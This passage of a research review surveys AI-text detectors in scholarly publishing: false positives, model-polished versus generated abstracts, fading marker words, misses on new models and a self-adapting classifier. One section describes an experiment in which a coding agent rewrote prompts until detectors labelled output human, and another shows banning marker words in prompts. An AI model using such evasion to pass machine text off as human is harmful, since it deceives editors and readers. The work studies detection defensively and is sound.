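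Freddie deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, raises a different problem, that Pangram's rating of a passage can depend on the text submitted with it. A reader accused deBoer of using AI for part of an essay from about a year before. Pangram rated that section, about 300 words long, as 100% AI, but rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words as 100% human, both with high confidence. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, some of them were rated human. DeBoer could also get Pangram to rate machine text as human by surrounding it with human text, and human text as AI by surrounding it with machine text.

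If deBoer wrote every word, as deBoer says, the verdict on the whole essay was right and the one on the section was a false positive. The two verdicts can differ because a detector that splits a long text into windows usually won't split it where the section begins and ends, so it scores the disputed words together with the text around them. Changing the window size also had a large effect on the NeurIPS submissions. The example shows that whoever chooses what to paste can influence the result, even when the detector reports "high confidence".

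The published false positive rate for a randomly chosen text doesn't apply to that section, because the reader picked the part of a long essay that sounded most like a chatbot and had years of other posts to choose from. This amounts to searching many passages by eye and reporting the worst one. An editor who pastes only the most suspicious paragraph of a manuscript into a detector does the same thing.

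In repeated tests, Pangram flags almost no papers or books from before 2022, and its defenders cite this as evidence that it rarely flags human writing. This is strong evidence about its average false positive rate, and I think it settles that Pangram is better than a coin toss.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Suppose that one submission in twenty is machine-written and that a detector catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags one human text in 24,000, as Pangram claims, 99.9% of its flags are correct. If the rate for a particular kind of writer is 1%, only 83% of its flags are correct for that group. The reliability of a single flag depends on the false positive rate for people who write like the accused, and the average over a large test set can hide a group with a much higher rate. For fiction, Jabarian and Imas used English novels from before 2000, and Epoch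 AI used work by established published authors. Neither test gives a rate for African writers, or for a first-time author with an unusual style. This doesn't show that the Caine Prize flag was wrong, but it limits how far the 1 in 24,000 figure can be relied on.

### What a flag can justify

A high score on a long, complete text, from a detector with a strict threshold, is good evidence that a model produced much of the wording. The evidence is much weaker if the text is short, if someone selected the passage, or if only one window in a long paper triggered the flag. Detectors also flag some text that a model only polished, so even a correct flag can't establish who had the ideas, who ran the experiment, or whether the author broke a rule. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which itself relies on a detector, warns that a flag supports a much narrower claim than one about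 authorship.

Innocent authors also have trouble disproving a flag. Plagiarism software shows the source that an author copied, so anyone can compare the two texts. A detector gives a score and perhaps some highlighted sentences, but no evidence that an author could refute. The author has to bring other evidence, such as drafts, a revision history or notes, and some honest authors will not have kept any.

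Pangram compares its product to a metal detector, whose alarm is a reason to search someone, not to arrest them. It recommends that teachers talk with the student and look at the revision history. A journal could similarly ask authors for earlier versions and an account of how they used a model.

Many universities have rejected detectors. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, coded 55 policy documents, most of them from universities and nearly half from the United Kingdom. Of the 23 that take a position on detectors, 16 reject them, five allow them only as an indicator and one requires them. Ansari supports the case against detection with 2023 studies by Weber-Wulff and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues. The error rates in those studies no longer describe the best tools, so a policy that relies on them alone needs a better argument, such as how hard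 it is for a writer to answer a flag.

Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that a suspicious submission should be rejected without an accusation. This protects the author's reputation, and it may be fair at a magazine that rejects nearly everything. At a scientific journal, such a rejection can delay a paper by months, and authors who never learn the reason can't send the drafts that would have shown that they wrote it.

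## Text written by people and edited by a model

An author whose paper is flagged as machine-written may be able to use old drafts to prove that the work is their own, but still have to admit that a model edited it. Whether the flag was a mistake then depends on what the journal counts as machine text, and much of the dispute over detectors' accuracy is about that definition.

Karr and colleagues tested detectors on edited text, starting from 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three more versions of each: a polished abstract, an abstract polished with access to the whole paper, and a new abstract written from the paper alone. Pangram and GPTZero scored all four versions, and the researchers counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

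| Version | Pangram, 2013–2015 | GPTZero, 2013–2015 | Pangram, 2023–2025 | GPTZero, 2023–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Polished with the paper at hand | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the paper | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The older abstracts show how much the definition matters, because their origin is certain. The comparison uses the 306 originals, 306 polished abstracts and 306 new ones. A journal that bans models needs a detector to flag the polished and new abstracts, while a journal that allows polishing needs it to flag only the new ones. The table gives the share of the 918 texts that each detector classifies correctly under each rule.

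| Rule | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any model use counts as machine text | 87% | 74% |
| Only text that a model generated counts | 78% | 82% |

Pangram is more accurate for the journal that bans models, while GPTZero is more accurate for the journal that allows polishing. Both rows use the same detector scores, and GPTZero does better in the second only because it flags less of the polished text.

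Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize acceptable editing, but they told Gemini to rewrite each abstract "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. They acknowledge that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to fixing grammar. Saha and colleagues had a model edit peer reviews for grammar, flow and clarity, and Pangram flagged a far smaller share of them. The two studies also used different texts and models, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 64% figure is a poor guide to the risk for an author who uses a model only to correct grammar.

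Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of the machine abstracts in the same study after deliberate rewriting to escape detection.

### Flags on recent abstracts

The flags on the 2023–2025 originals may be correct, since the authors could have used a model, and the older abstracts suggest that most of these flags are. Pangram flagged none of the 306 older abstracts, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about four of the 336 recent originals, but it flagged 50. The rest must come from model use or from a change in how people write. Vendors advertise false positive rates of under 1%. Karr and colleagues compare these with their flag rates on recent originals, but the comparable figure in their data is the 0% flag rate on older abstracts.

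Pangram flagged 2 of 95 recent abstracts in chemistry, 8 of 83 in computer science, 19 of 79 in political science and 21 of 79 in theology. Bias against humanities prose could explain these differences. Texts with many long words and many words from a standard academic vocabulary list tended to score higher, and texts with many numbers and symbols tended to score lower. But Karr and colleagues calculated these correlations on the originals and Gemini's rewrites together, so the correlations may partly reflect how Gemini writes. Pangram also flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which would be unlikely if it were strongly biased against theological prose.

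Pangram detects polishing better in some fields, but this explains little of the gap in flag rates between them. It flagged 92% of the polished recent abstracts in theology and 74% of those in chemistry. Dividing the flag rates on originals by these figures gives 29% for theology and 3% for chemistry, nearly as large a gap as before the adjustment.

Kousha and Thelwall found that marker words spread fastest in the sciences and engineering and much more slowly in the humanities, so the gap may not come from more model use in theology. Both results could be right if chemists mostly have models make small corrections, which can add marker words without Pangram flagging the text, while theologians who use models have them rewrite whole abstracts. Neither study tests this, and 79 abstracts is a small sample.

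Pangram also flagged recent abstracts more often than older ones after Gemini had polished them. It had flagged 14.9% of the recent abstracts before polishing. If all of those had stayed flagged, and the rest had been flagged at the same rate as the older abstracts, the total would have been about 70%, but it was 80.1%. Some authors may have already used a model too lightly for Pangram to detect, so that Gemini's edits added to earlier ones, or authors may now write more like models without using one.

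### What marker words register

Counting marker words does not require deciding which edited texts to flag, but the counts rise whether a model polished a paper or drafted it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) show that polishing alone is enough to raise them. They compared 37,760 papers on language processing from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that the later papers tended to use more formal words in place of plain ones, such as "enhance" for "improve".

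They then had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, using ten prompts based on those that colleagues and students said they used. Some prompts asked for general polishing, and others for better coherence or grammar. Some of the words whose use rose most in the published papers also distinguished the improved passages from their originals. People had written all the original passages, so the model's editing alone produced this change in vocabulary.

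A frequency gap of ten points could therefore mean that models drafted a tenth of the papers, polished a tenth, or did some of each. The 89% that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers is ambiguous in the same way. The mixture estimator excludes the lightest edits but gives no separate figure for heavier polishing.

### Whole papers or single passages

The style of a paper should change abruptly where a section written by a model meets text written by a person, but not if a model edited the whole paper. In *GPT Editors, Not Authors* (2025), DeHaan, Liu and colleagues at Indiana University looked for such changes in 2,408 arXiv papers from January 2023 to May 2025.

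The researchers gave each word a weight by comparing papers from 2021 with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. For each newer paper, they joined the abstract, introduction and conclusion and kept a running total of the weights. An algorithm then searched for points where the total began to rise or fall at a different rate. They measured the strength of the clearest break by making the algorithm stricter until it found no breaks.

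After correcting for length, DeHaan and colleagues found that papers with more model-like wording had no stronger breaks than other papers (correlation of −0.02). Papers with model-like wording in one of their three parts also tended to have it in the others (correlations of 0.56 to 0.62). The researchers conclude that authors who use a model tend to use it throughout a paper, mostly for editing or translation.

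A paper that a model generated from start to finish would have no breaks either, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't tell it from an edited one. The measure is also weak. When they added a machine-written paragraph about a fifth as long as the original human text, the average break strength rose from 0.39 to 0.45. Individual texts typically differed from their group's average by more than twice that increase, so a modest number of papers with one generated section could easily go unnoticed. The correlations between parts could also come partly from authors' own habits, since a person who likes formal words will use them in both the abstract and the conclusion.

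Other evidence supports a weaker version of the conclusion. In the 2026 arXiv papers that Li and colleagues studied, when MELD flagged one section of a paper, it flagged only about half of the others. It would have flagged all of them if every author who used a model had used it evenly and MELD had missed nothing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that biomedical authors use models about twice as often for discussion passages as for methods.

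### Grading the amount of editing

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) argue in *EditLens* that when a model edits a whole text, it makes no sense to label each sentence human or machine, because every sentence mixes the author's ideas with the model's wording. Their detector, EditLens, instead gives the text a score from 0 to 1 for how much a model changed it.

To train it, they had three models edit human texts, drawing on a collection of 303 instructions. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its source, for example by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. EditLens learned to predict this distance from the edited version alone, since an editor never sees the original draft. If $y$ is the edited text, $X$ the unknown original and $\Delta$ the distance between them, the best possible prediction is an average over all the originals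 that could have led to $y$:

$$f^*(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(X,y)\mid Y=y\right]$$

If half of the people who submit the same text had a model change their draft by 0.1 and the other half by 0.7, the best score a detector can give the text is 0.4, which is wrong for all of them.

The researchers compared EditLens with other detectors at sorting texts into human-written, model-edited and model-generated. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's texts that a detector labels correctly with the share of its labels for that group that are correct.

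| Detector | Human | Edited | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 76.4% | 43.2% | 89.0% |
| GPTZero | 77.3% | 50.9% | 89.8% |
| EditLens | 90.4% | 86.8% | 94.1% |

Pangram did poorly on edited text because it gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. Its best threshold was 0.001 for catching any use of a model and 0.998 for picking out fully generated text. Karr and colleagues found much the same with a later version. Raising its threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of polished recent abstracts it flagged only from 85.1% to 79.8%. A journal therefore can't avoid flagging polished text by raising such a detector's threshold a little.

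EditLens's scores follow the size of an edit more closely. Thai and colleagues ran about 200 texts through nine preset commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant. The command "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. When the researchers edited a text five times in a row, the average score rose with each edit.

The four developers of EditLens, three of whom work at Pangram, trained it on reviews, news, web articles and stories, but no scientific papers. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) independently tested two smaller versions of EditLens on texts that included arXiv abstracts. They had three open models edit 1,000 human texts under 31 instructions, which gave 273,420 edited versions for analysis. The two versions of EditLens separated edited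 from human text with AUROCs of 94% and 97%, but edited from generated text with only 71% and 85%, and a journal that allows editing but bans generation needs the second distinction.

Shan and colleagues also tried a simple classifier that uses 14 measures of style, such as how varied the vocabulary is. It had the opposite strengths, with an AUROC of 98% for telling edited text from generated text but only 80% for telling edited text from human text. Generated text had a much more varied vocabulary than human text, while edited text was only slightly more varied than its source. Averaging this classifier's score with that of the better EditLens version raised these AUROCs to 99% and 94%. However, all the edits came from open models, and authors may use others.

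A single score also doesn't show how the editing is distributed. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates the editing word by word and separates its scope (how much of the text the model changed) from its intensity (how heavily the model changed that part). The overall score is the product of the two. A paper with a quarter of its text rewritten at an intensity of 0.8 and a paper edited throughout at 0.2 would both score 0.2, although a journal might object only to the first. MixDetect's overall scores rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94, but the two could share the same errors.

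Some detectors' scores vary widely without tracking how much a model edited the text. Geng and Poibeau had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's essay on whether machines can think, using four nearly identical prompts. Fast-DetectGPT, the training-free detector, gave Turing's own paragraph a 33% probability of being machine-written, and ten of the 20 model versions scored lower. GPT-3.5's version scored 27% when the prompt began "Polish" and 79% when it began "Please polish". The test used only one paragraph, and running the same prompt twice might also have given different results.

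### Who wrote first

MELD classifies machine text by the task the model performed: generating, polishing, paraphrasing, summarising, expanding or making the text sound more natural. Li and colleagues report that it identifies the right task for 95.6% of machine texts in their validation set. From these classifications, they found that models generated fewer than 2% of flagged arXiv sections from scratch. The validation texts came from the same sources as the training data, so accuracy could be much lower on real papers, whose authors write their own prompts.

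Detection is also difficult in the reverse case, where a person edits text written by a model. On Beemo, a collection of machine text edited by experts, MELD's AUROC was only 82%, and three other detectors reached between 51% and 69%. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels may partly explain the low scores, because the test may count some lightly edited machine text as human. A detector that correctly recognised the model's wording would then be marked wrong.

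On the same collection, EditLens's score fell after the expert's edits in 88.9% of documents, by 0.33 on average. An intermediate score can therefore come from a model's draft that a person revised or from a person's draft that a model revised, and a journal that forbids generated text would treat the two differently. For this reason, *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) proposes a detector with four categories that distinguishes who created a text from who edited it.

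## New models: fading marker words and missed detections

Word counts, trained classifiers and training-free scores all depend on features of text from the models available when the methods were developed, so any of them can become less accurate when authors switch to newer models. Watermarks are less affected because detection relies on a pattern produced by a key, not on writing style, and a provider can use the same key in its next model.

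### The rise and fall of "delve"

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words month by month in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" peaked in the first three months of 2024. From April, both "delve" and "intricate" declined, while "significant" and "additionally" kept rising.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 suspected marker words in the full text of 1.25 million papers from the publisher MDPI. The table gives the share of papers that contain each word at least once, counting only the exact form shown.

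| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| crucial | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| leveraging | 1.2% | 3.9% | 10.6% | 15.7% |
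| paradigm | 4.8% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| synergy | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 6.7% |

Thirty of the 80 words became less common in 2025. "Enhance", "underscore" and "leveraging" still worked as markers that year, and their use was increasing. "Crucial" and "pivotal" had levelled off at a high rate. "Paradigm" and "synergy" hardly changed in frequency until 2024 and then nearly doubled within a year, so a list drawn up in 2024 would have left them out.

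*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) also finds, across four sets of abstracts, that the use of some marker words keeps accelerating while others rise sharply and then decline. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, concludes that a list of marker words validated for one year soon becomes outdated.

### New models or cautious authors

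Either newer models use "delve" less, or authors delete it because they know it looks suspicious. Christoph Leiter and colleagues, who also noticed the drop, attribute it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta object that the decline started in April, before that release. In March and April, two widely read papers had named "intricate", "pivotal", "realm", "showcasing" and several other words as signs of ChatGPT. A third paper, by Geng and Trotta, named "significant" and "crucial" but was cited far less, and use of "significant" kept rising. That word is also so common that few readers would suspect an author who used it.

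The timing makes GPT-4o an unlikely trigger, but smaller updates to the models authors were already using could still be responsible. Geng and Trotta also show that avoiding the words takes little effort. They had GPT-4o mini revise abstracts, once with a plain instruction and once with an added ban on "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing". The ban made the four words rarer, though some still appeared.

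In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT, using the same prompts for every model. The newer models still dropped "delve" and "intricate", even though no author was choosing which words to keep.

Trends also changed for some words that nobody had publicised. "Together" became rarer in arXiv abstracts and then rapidly more common, and newer models use it more than older ones do. "Furthermore" rose sharply and then fell back towards its old trend. All the models tested use it heavily except GPT-5 nano, one of the newest. In titles, "via" and "beyond" exceeded their expected frequency only from 2025, and newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek's use them there more often than people do.

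I think both causes are real but acted at different times. Cautious authors best explain why the decline began in the spring of 2024, within weeks of the publicity. Newer models better explain why it continued, since by 2025 even an author who had never heard of the problem would have got a draft without "delve". Common words are safer markers because cautious authors remove words that are rare enough to notice, but a new model can change its use of any word.

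### What fading words do to an estimate

A word's frequency gap is still a valid lower bound on model use after the word fades, but a poor one. In the MDPI papers, the gap for "delve" fell from 4.4 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2025, measured against 2022. Anyone who tracked only that word would conclude that model use had dropped by almost two thirds. By contrast, the gap for "enhance" was nearly 33 points in 2025, measured against the roughly 32.5% of papers that would have contained it if it had kept rising at its 2021–2022 pace.

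A faded word is also weaker evidence that a model was used on a particular paper. If human use of these words stayed at its 2022 level, at least 90% of the 2024 papers containing "delve" would not have contained it without a model. In 2025 this lower bound was 76% for "delve" and 97% for "underscore".

The remedy is to reselect the marker words each year. Sanger and Maurer chose a new set of rare words for 2025 for their engineering abstracts, and the share of abstracts containing one of them was 28.5 percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2022. There are many words to choose from, since *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds just over a thousand whose use shifted after 2022.

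New models are a harder problem for the mixture estimator, because it compares papers with the word frequencies of particular models. Suppose an older model uses "intricate" three times as often as people do, while a newer one uses it as often as people do. If the older model writes 10% of a collection and the newer one 20%, "intricate" will be 1.2 times as common as before. An estimator fitted only to the older model will put the machine-written share at 10% and miss two thirds of the machine-written text.

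Geng and colleagues deal with this by including several models at once. For each word $w$ they divide the observed frequency by the frequency that the trend from before 2022 predicts. If $\eta_0$ is the share of text that people wrote, $\eta_m$ the share from model $m$, and $f_w^m/f_w^0$ the model's frequency for the word relative to people's, then the ratio should be about

$$r_w \approx \eta_0+\sum_m \eta_m\,\frac{f_w^m}{f_w^0}$$

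A computer finds the shares that add up to one and best fit all the words together. In the example, suppose the newer model uses "paradigm" three times as often as people do and the older one uses it as often as people do. "Paradigm" will then be 1.4 times as common as before. The only shares that fit both words are 70% human, 10% older model and 20% newer model.

Using 2,741 common words, this method estimates that the share of arXiv abstracts with text in the style of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, rose and then fell. The estimates were close to zero before October 2022, as expected. The share for each model is less certain than the total, because different models write alike. Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of four models had revised an abstract, and they were right only about 60% of the time. Someone also has to add each new model to the method's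 list.

### Classifiers tested on a model they have not seen

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, measured the same effect on trained classifiers. Five models each summarised 2,500 arXiv abstracts from 2020 and wrote a new abstract from each summary. For each model, the researchers trained a small neural classifier on single sentences, then ran it on sentences from all five models.

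Classifiers nearly always detected more than 89% of the sentences written by the model they were trained on, a high rate for single sentences. They often detected far fewer from other models. For example, the classifier trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the sentences written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The machine text was still recognisable, since a classifier trained on gpt-oss-120b could detect it. But many different rules separate human text from Llama's text perfectly, and training on those texts gives a classifier no reason to choose one that also works for gpt-oss. For example, a classifier might rely on a phrase that Llama overuses when a habit common to both models would have worked as well.

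Classifiers trained on one model's text worked better on text from similar models. Their performance dropped less between five versions of Google's Gemini than between models from different companies. Across pairs of models, a classifier trained on one model tended to catch more of the other's text when the two models' sentences were harder to tell apart (correlation of 0.76).

But models from the same developer don't always write alike. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained classifiers on essays that seven OpenAI models wrote for a graduate admissions test. Classifiers trained on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 or o3-mini generally detected essays from the others in that group, with AUROCs above 80%. They did poorly on o4-mini and GPT-5, whose essays resembled each other but not those of the earlier models. A classifier trained on all seven detected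 each very well. The study used only two essay questions and 100 human essays, and it didn't test scientific papers.

Training-free detectors can also fail on new models, even though they have no training set to go out of date. When Ren and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on whole abstracts, it reliably detected those written by some models, including Llama 3.3, but its AUROC for GPT-5.5 was below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

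### Pangram and GPT-5.4

Commercial detectors can miss text from a new model even though they are trained on text from many. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it and several older models rewrite the same 100 arXiv abstracts from 2010, then submitted the results to Pangram 3.2. Pangram labelled 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted and the rest as fully human. It caught nearly all of the older models' abstracts and labelled every original correctly. Version 3.3.2, released in May, did much better on GPT-5.4.

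Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at about the time of the first test. With 100 abstracts, the 34% has a margin of error of about nine points, so chance can't explain the gap. Ren and colleagues suggest that the gap might be due to the length of the texts, or to their prompt and abstracts being unlike the material Pangram had trained on.

Pangram may have missed the new model's abstracts because the model and the prompt were both unfamiliar. The prompt alone doesn't explain the misses, because Pangram detected the older models' abstracts, which came from the same prompt. The new model alone doesn't explain them either, if Pangram's own figure is right. Ren and colleagues saw something similar in their own classifiers, which missed more text when both the model and the prompt were new than when only the model was.

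Nakajima and Mizuno also had models condense abstracts and write them out again, and Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's versions. This is close to drafting from notes, so similar misses are likely with real manuscripts.

An editor would probably not notice that a detector was missing text from newer models. The false positive rate stays the same, so honest authors have no new reason to complain, and the number of flags falls. Suppose that 20% of a journal's submissions are machine-written and its detector catches 96% of them, for a flag rate of about 19%. If half of those submissions instead came from a model whose text the detector catches only 34% of the time, the flag rate would drop to 13%, and model use would appear to have fallen by a third.

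This may already have affected counts of machine-written scientific papers. Li and colleagues found that MELD's scores levelled off or fell in some AI-related fields in the first seven months of 2026. MELD's measure of how far a text lies from all the human and machine writing it was trained on also shifted in that period. They therefore suspect a change in the models' style more than a decline in use.

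### Tests that found little loss

MELD still caught about 98% of the arXiv passages rewritten by two DeepSeek models, although its training data included no text from that model family. The main reason is probably that MELD was trained on text from 78 models, while Ren and colleagues' classifiers were trained on one each. MELD also scored passages of several hundred words, which contain far more evidence than a sentence.

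The test was easier than a real change of model in one respect, because the DeepSeek rewrites came from the same instructions that had produced MELD's training text, and only the model was new. The test on four chat models from late 2025 and 2026 used other prompts, and MELD caught 99.3% of the texts by GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller relative of the model that Pangram mostly missed. But those models wrote their texts from scratch on a given topic, so they had less human material to draw on.

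Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, used 15 general-purpose language models from three generations as both writers and detectors. Each model wrote 1,000 texts of 150 to 300 words on general subjects and judged all the machine texts along with 1,000 human ones.

| Generation of the judges | Missed texts by 2023–early 2024 models | Missed texts by 2024–2025 models | Missed texts by 2026 models | Human texts flagged |
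| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–2025 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The 2026 judges missed about twice as many texts by models of their own generation as texts by older models, but the age of the judge mattered much more than the age of the model that wrote the text.

Averaged over all 15 judges, texts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were the hardest to detect, with a mean F1 score of 64.1%, and texts by Llama 3.3 were the easiest, at 74%. This ranking depends heavily on the older judges, which missed most machine text whichever model wrote it. Among the eight judges from 2026, the mean for Opus 4.7 was about 91%, and texts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, were slightly harder to detect, at about 88%. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98.9% on Opus 4.7's texts and had its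 lowest score, 93.9%, on its own.

The next table compares these results with the others. In every row, the detector was probably not trained on output from the model that generated the text.

| Detector | Writer of the text | Detection rate | Human texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small classifier trained on Llama 3.3 | gpt-oss-120b, single sentences | 55% | Threshold not matched to a fixed rate |
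| Pangram 3.2 | GPT-5.4, abstracts | 34% | 0 of 100 |
| Pangram, tested by Nakajima and Mizuno | Muse-Glimmer, abstracts | 20% | 1 of 5,000 |
| MELD | Two DeepSeek models, arXiv passages | 98% | 1% |
| Eight prompted models from 2026 | The same eight models, general texts | 87% | 3.6% |

Part of the difference between Pangram and MELD comes from their thresholds. Pangram flagged almost no human abstracts, and a detector that strict also misses some machine-written ones. None of these studies tested both detectors on abstracts from the same new model, so the table can't show which would work better on new models.

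### Retraining and adding a model family

The usual remedy is to add text from the new model to the training set and retrain the classifier. Hao's combined classifier and Pangram's improvement on GPT-5.4 both suggest that this works, and the text is easy to generate once a model is public. The drawback is the delay, which was roughly two months between GPT-5.4's release and Pangram 3.3.2. In that time, Pangram would have classified many of the model's abstracts as human-written.

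MELD compares a text with human reference points and with one centre for each family of models. Li and colleagues also describe a quicker way to add a family. They average the positions of about 64 of its documents to get a new centre, then move that centre away from the nearest human reference point. The encoder and the existing centres do not change.

A user can do this within hours of a model's release, but it can help only if the encoder already places the new family's text away from human writing. A new centre can raise the combined score of any text, including human text, but can't lower it. Li and colleagues prove that the increase is tiny when a text scores far lower for the new family than for the existing ones. The increase may be larger for other texts, so a careful user would recalculate the threshold on human text afterwards.

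### Learning from the submissions themselves

Both remedies require knowing which model is in use and having labelled examples of its text. Ren and colleagues propose a method that needs neither. It relies on many authors using the same few models, which gives their texts shared habits even before anyone has identified the model. An odd phrase probably comes from a new model if it recurs in hundreds of submissions but hardly ever appears in older papers.

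The method requires a set of texts that people certainly wrote and a batch of submissions of unknown origin. It then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the submissions. Many submissions are human-written too, so at this stage the classifier can only separate the two groups partly.
2. Estimate what share of the submissions people wrote. Suppose that 20% of the known human texts get a "human" score above some high cut-off, and that 8% of the submissions do. If no machine text scores that high, the 8% are all human-written, and they should be 20% of the human-written submissions. People therefore wrote 8/20, or 40%, of the batch.
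3. Set aside the 40% of submissions that look most human. Treat the remaining 60% as machine text and train the classifier again on this cleaner contrast.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as the classifier improves, and then use it to score new submissions.

The reason this can work without labels is simple. Let $\lambda$ be the share of submissions that people wrote, and consider only rules that label all human text correctly. If such a rule labels a share $m$ of the machine texts "human", the share of all submissions that it labels "human" is

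$$\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,m$$

We don't know $\lambda$ or $m$, but we can count the submissions a rule labels "human". The rule with the lowest count must have the lowest $m$. If some rule can separate human and machine text perfectly, the lowest count is $\lambda$, and the rule that reaches it misses no machine text.

For the tests on new models, Ren and colleagues used about 310 abstracts known to be human-written and a batch built from about 940 other abstracts and their machine versions. Half of the sentences in the batch were machine-written. The adapted classifiers detected text from each new model about as well as classifiers trained on labelled text from that model, and sometimes better. On RAID, an ordinary classifier trained on the chat version of Llama caught 41% of the texts from the base version of MPT, while the adapted one caught 97%.

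The researchers also tested the method against evasion. They gave a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, access to a detector and had it revise a rewriting prompt until the detector classified most of the output as human-written. Pangram 3.3.2 detected 96% of ordinary abstracts by gpt-oss-120b but only 27% after rewriting, while the adapted classifier detected 93.3%. Over three rounds, they retrained an ordinary classifier on all the earlier evasions, and the agent found a new way to evade it each time, although it needed more attempts. In the last round, the ordinary classifier detected 49.2% of the disguised sentences and the adapted one detected 99%.

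An author can edit a text until a fixed detector passes it, but can't test it in advance against the adapted classifier, which learns from the batch in which the text arrives. The agent therefore had to practise on an earlier version of the classifier.

Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Ren and colleagues also tried a lighter version that updates the classifier as new texts arrive, in batches as small as two abstracts. They first trained the classifier jointly to detect machine text and to fill in hidden words. They then trained it on new submissions using only the second task, which adapts it to current language without any labels. This too restored much of its ability to catch disguised text.

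### What adaptation needs

The false positive rates in these experiments are too high for judging authors. In the last round, the adapted classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on machine-written and human text, was 94.4%. It detected 99% of the machine-written text, so it must have flagged about one human sentence in ten. On RAID, the adapted classifiers flagged between 3% and 13% of human texts, depending on the model. Ordinary classifiers did no better. Whole papers give more evidence than sentences, but an editor would still need a far stricter threshold than the one used here.

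The method also needs many submissions written with the same model. A server such as arXiv or a company such as Pangram receives enough text, but a small journal with 30 manuscripts a month doesn't. Batches with few machine-written texts are harder than those in the main experiments, where machine text made up half to three quarters of the sentences, though Ren and colleagues found that fairly small amounts of a new kind of machine text were enough to improve detection. They did not test human-written texts edited by a model, which make up much of real scientific writing and would blur the contrast that step 3 relies on.

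An adapting detector's result for a manuscript depends partly on what other people submitted at the time, so the same text could pass one month and fail the next. An author who appealed would have to contest a result from a version of the detector that no longer exists. Someone could also submit large numbers of texts to distort what the detector learns, a risk that Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

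The most serious requirement is that the known human texts be about as recent as the submissions. The method treats anything common in the submissions but rare in those texts as a sign of machine writing. If the human texts are several years old, new topics and changes in how people write will also look like such signs, and the classifier may learn to flag current human writing as machine-written.

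## Changes in human writing and the loss of reliable comparison text

New models make detectors miss machine text, while changes in the way people write produce false positives. Nobody can measure the second effect directly on current papers, because that would require recent papers that people certainly wrote without a model. Ren and colleagues studied the question on older papers instead.

### A detector trained on 2010 abstracts

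Ren and colleagues imagined that language models had spread soon after 2010, so that anyone developing a detector would have to take human training text from 2010 or earlier. Because people actually wrote every arXiv abstract up to 2020, the later abstracts can be used to test such a detector. The researchers sampled abstracts from every second year between 2010 and 2020 and had four models rewrite them. They trained a small neural classifier, which judged one sentence at a time, on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 machine-written ones. They then tested it on 1,000 human abstracts from each sampled year and as many machine versions.

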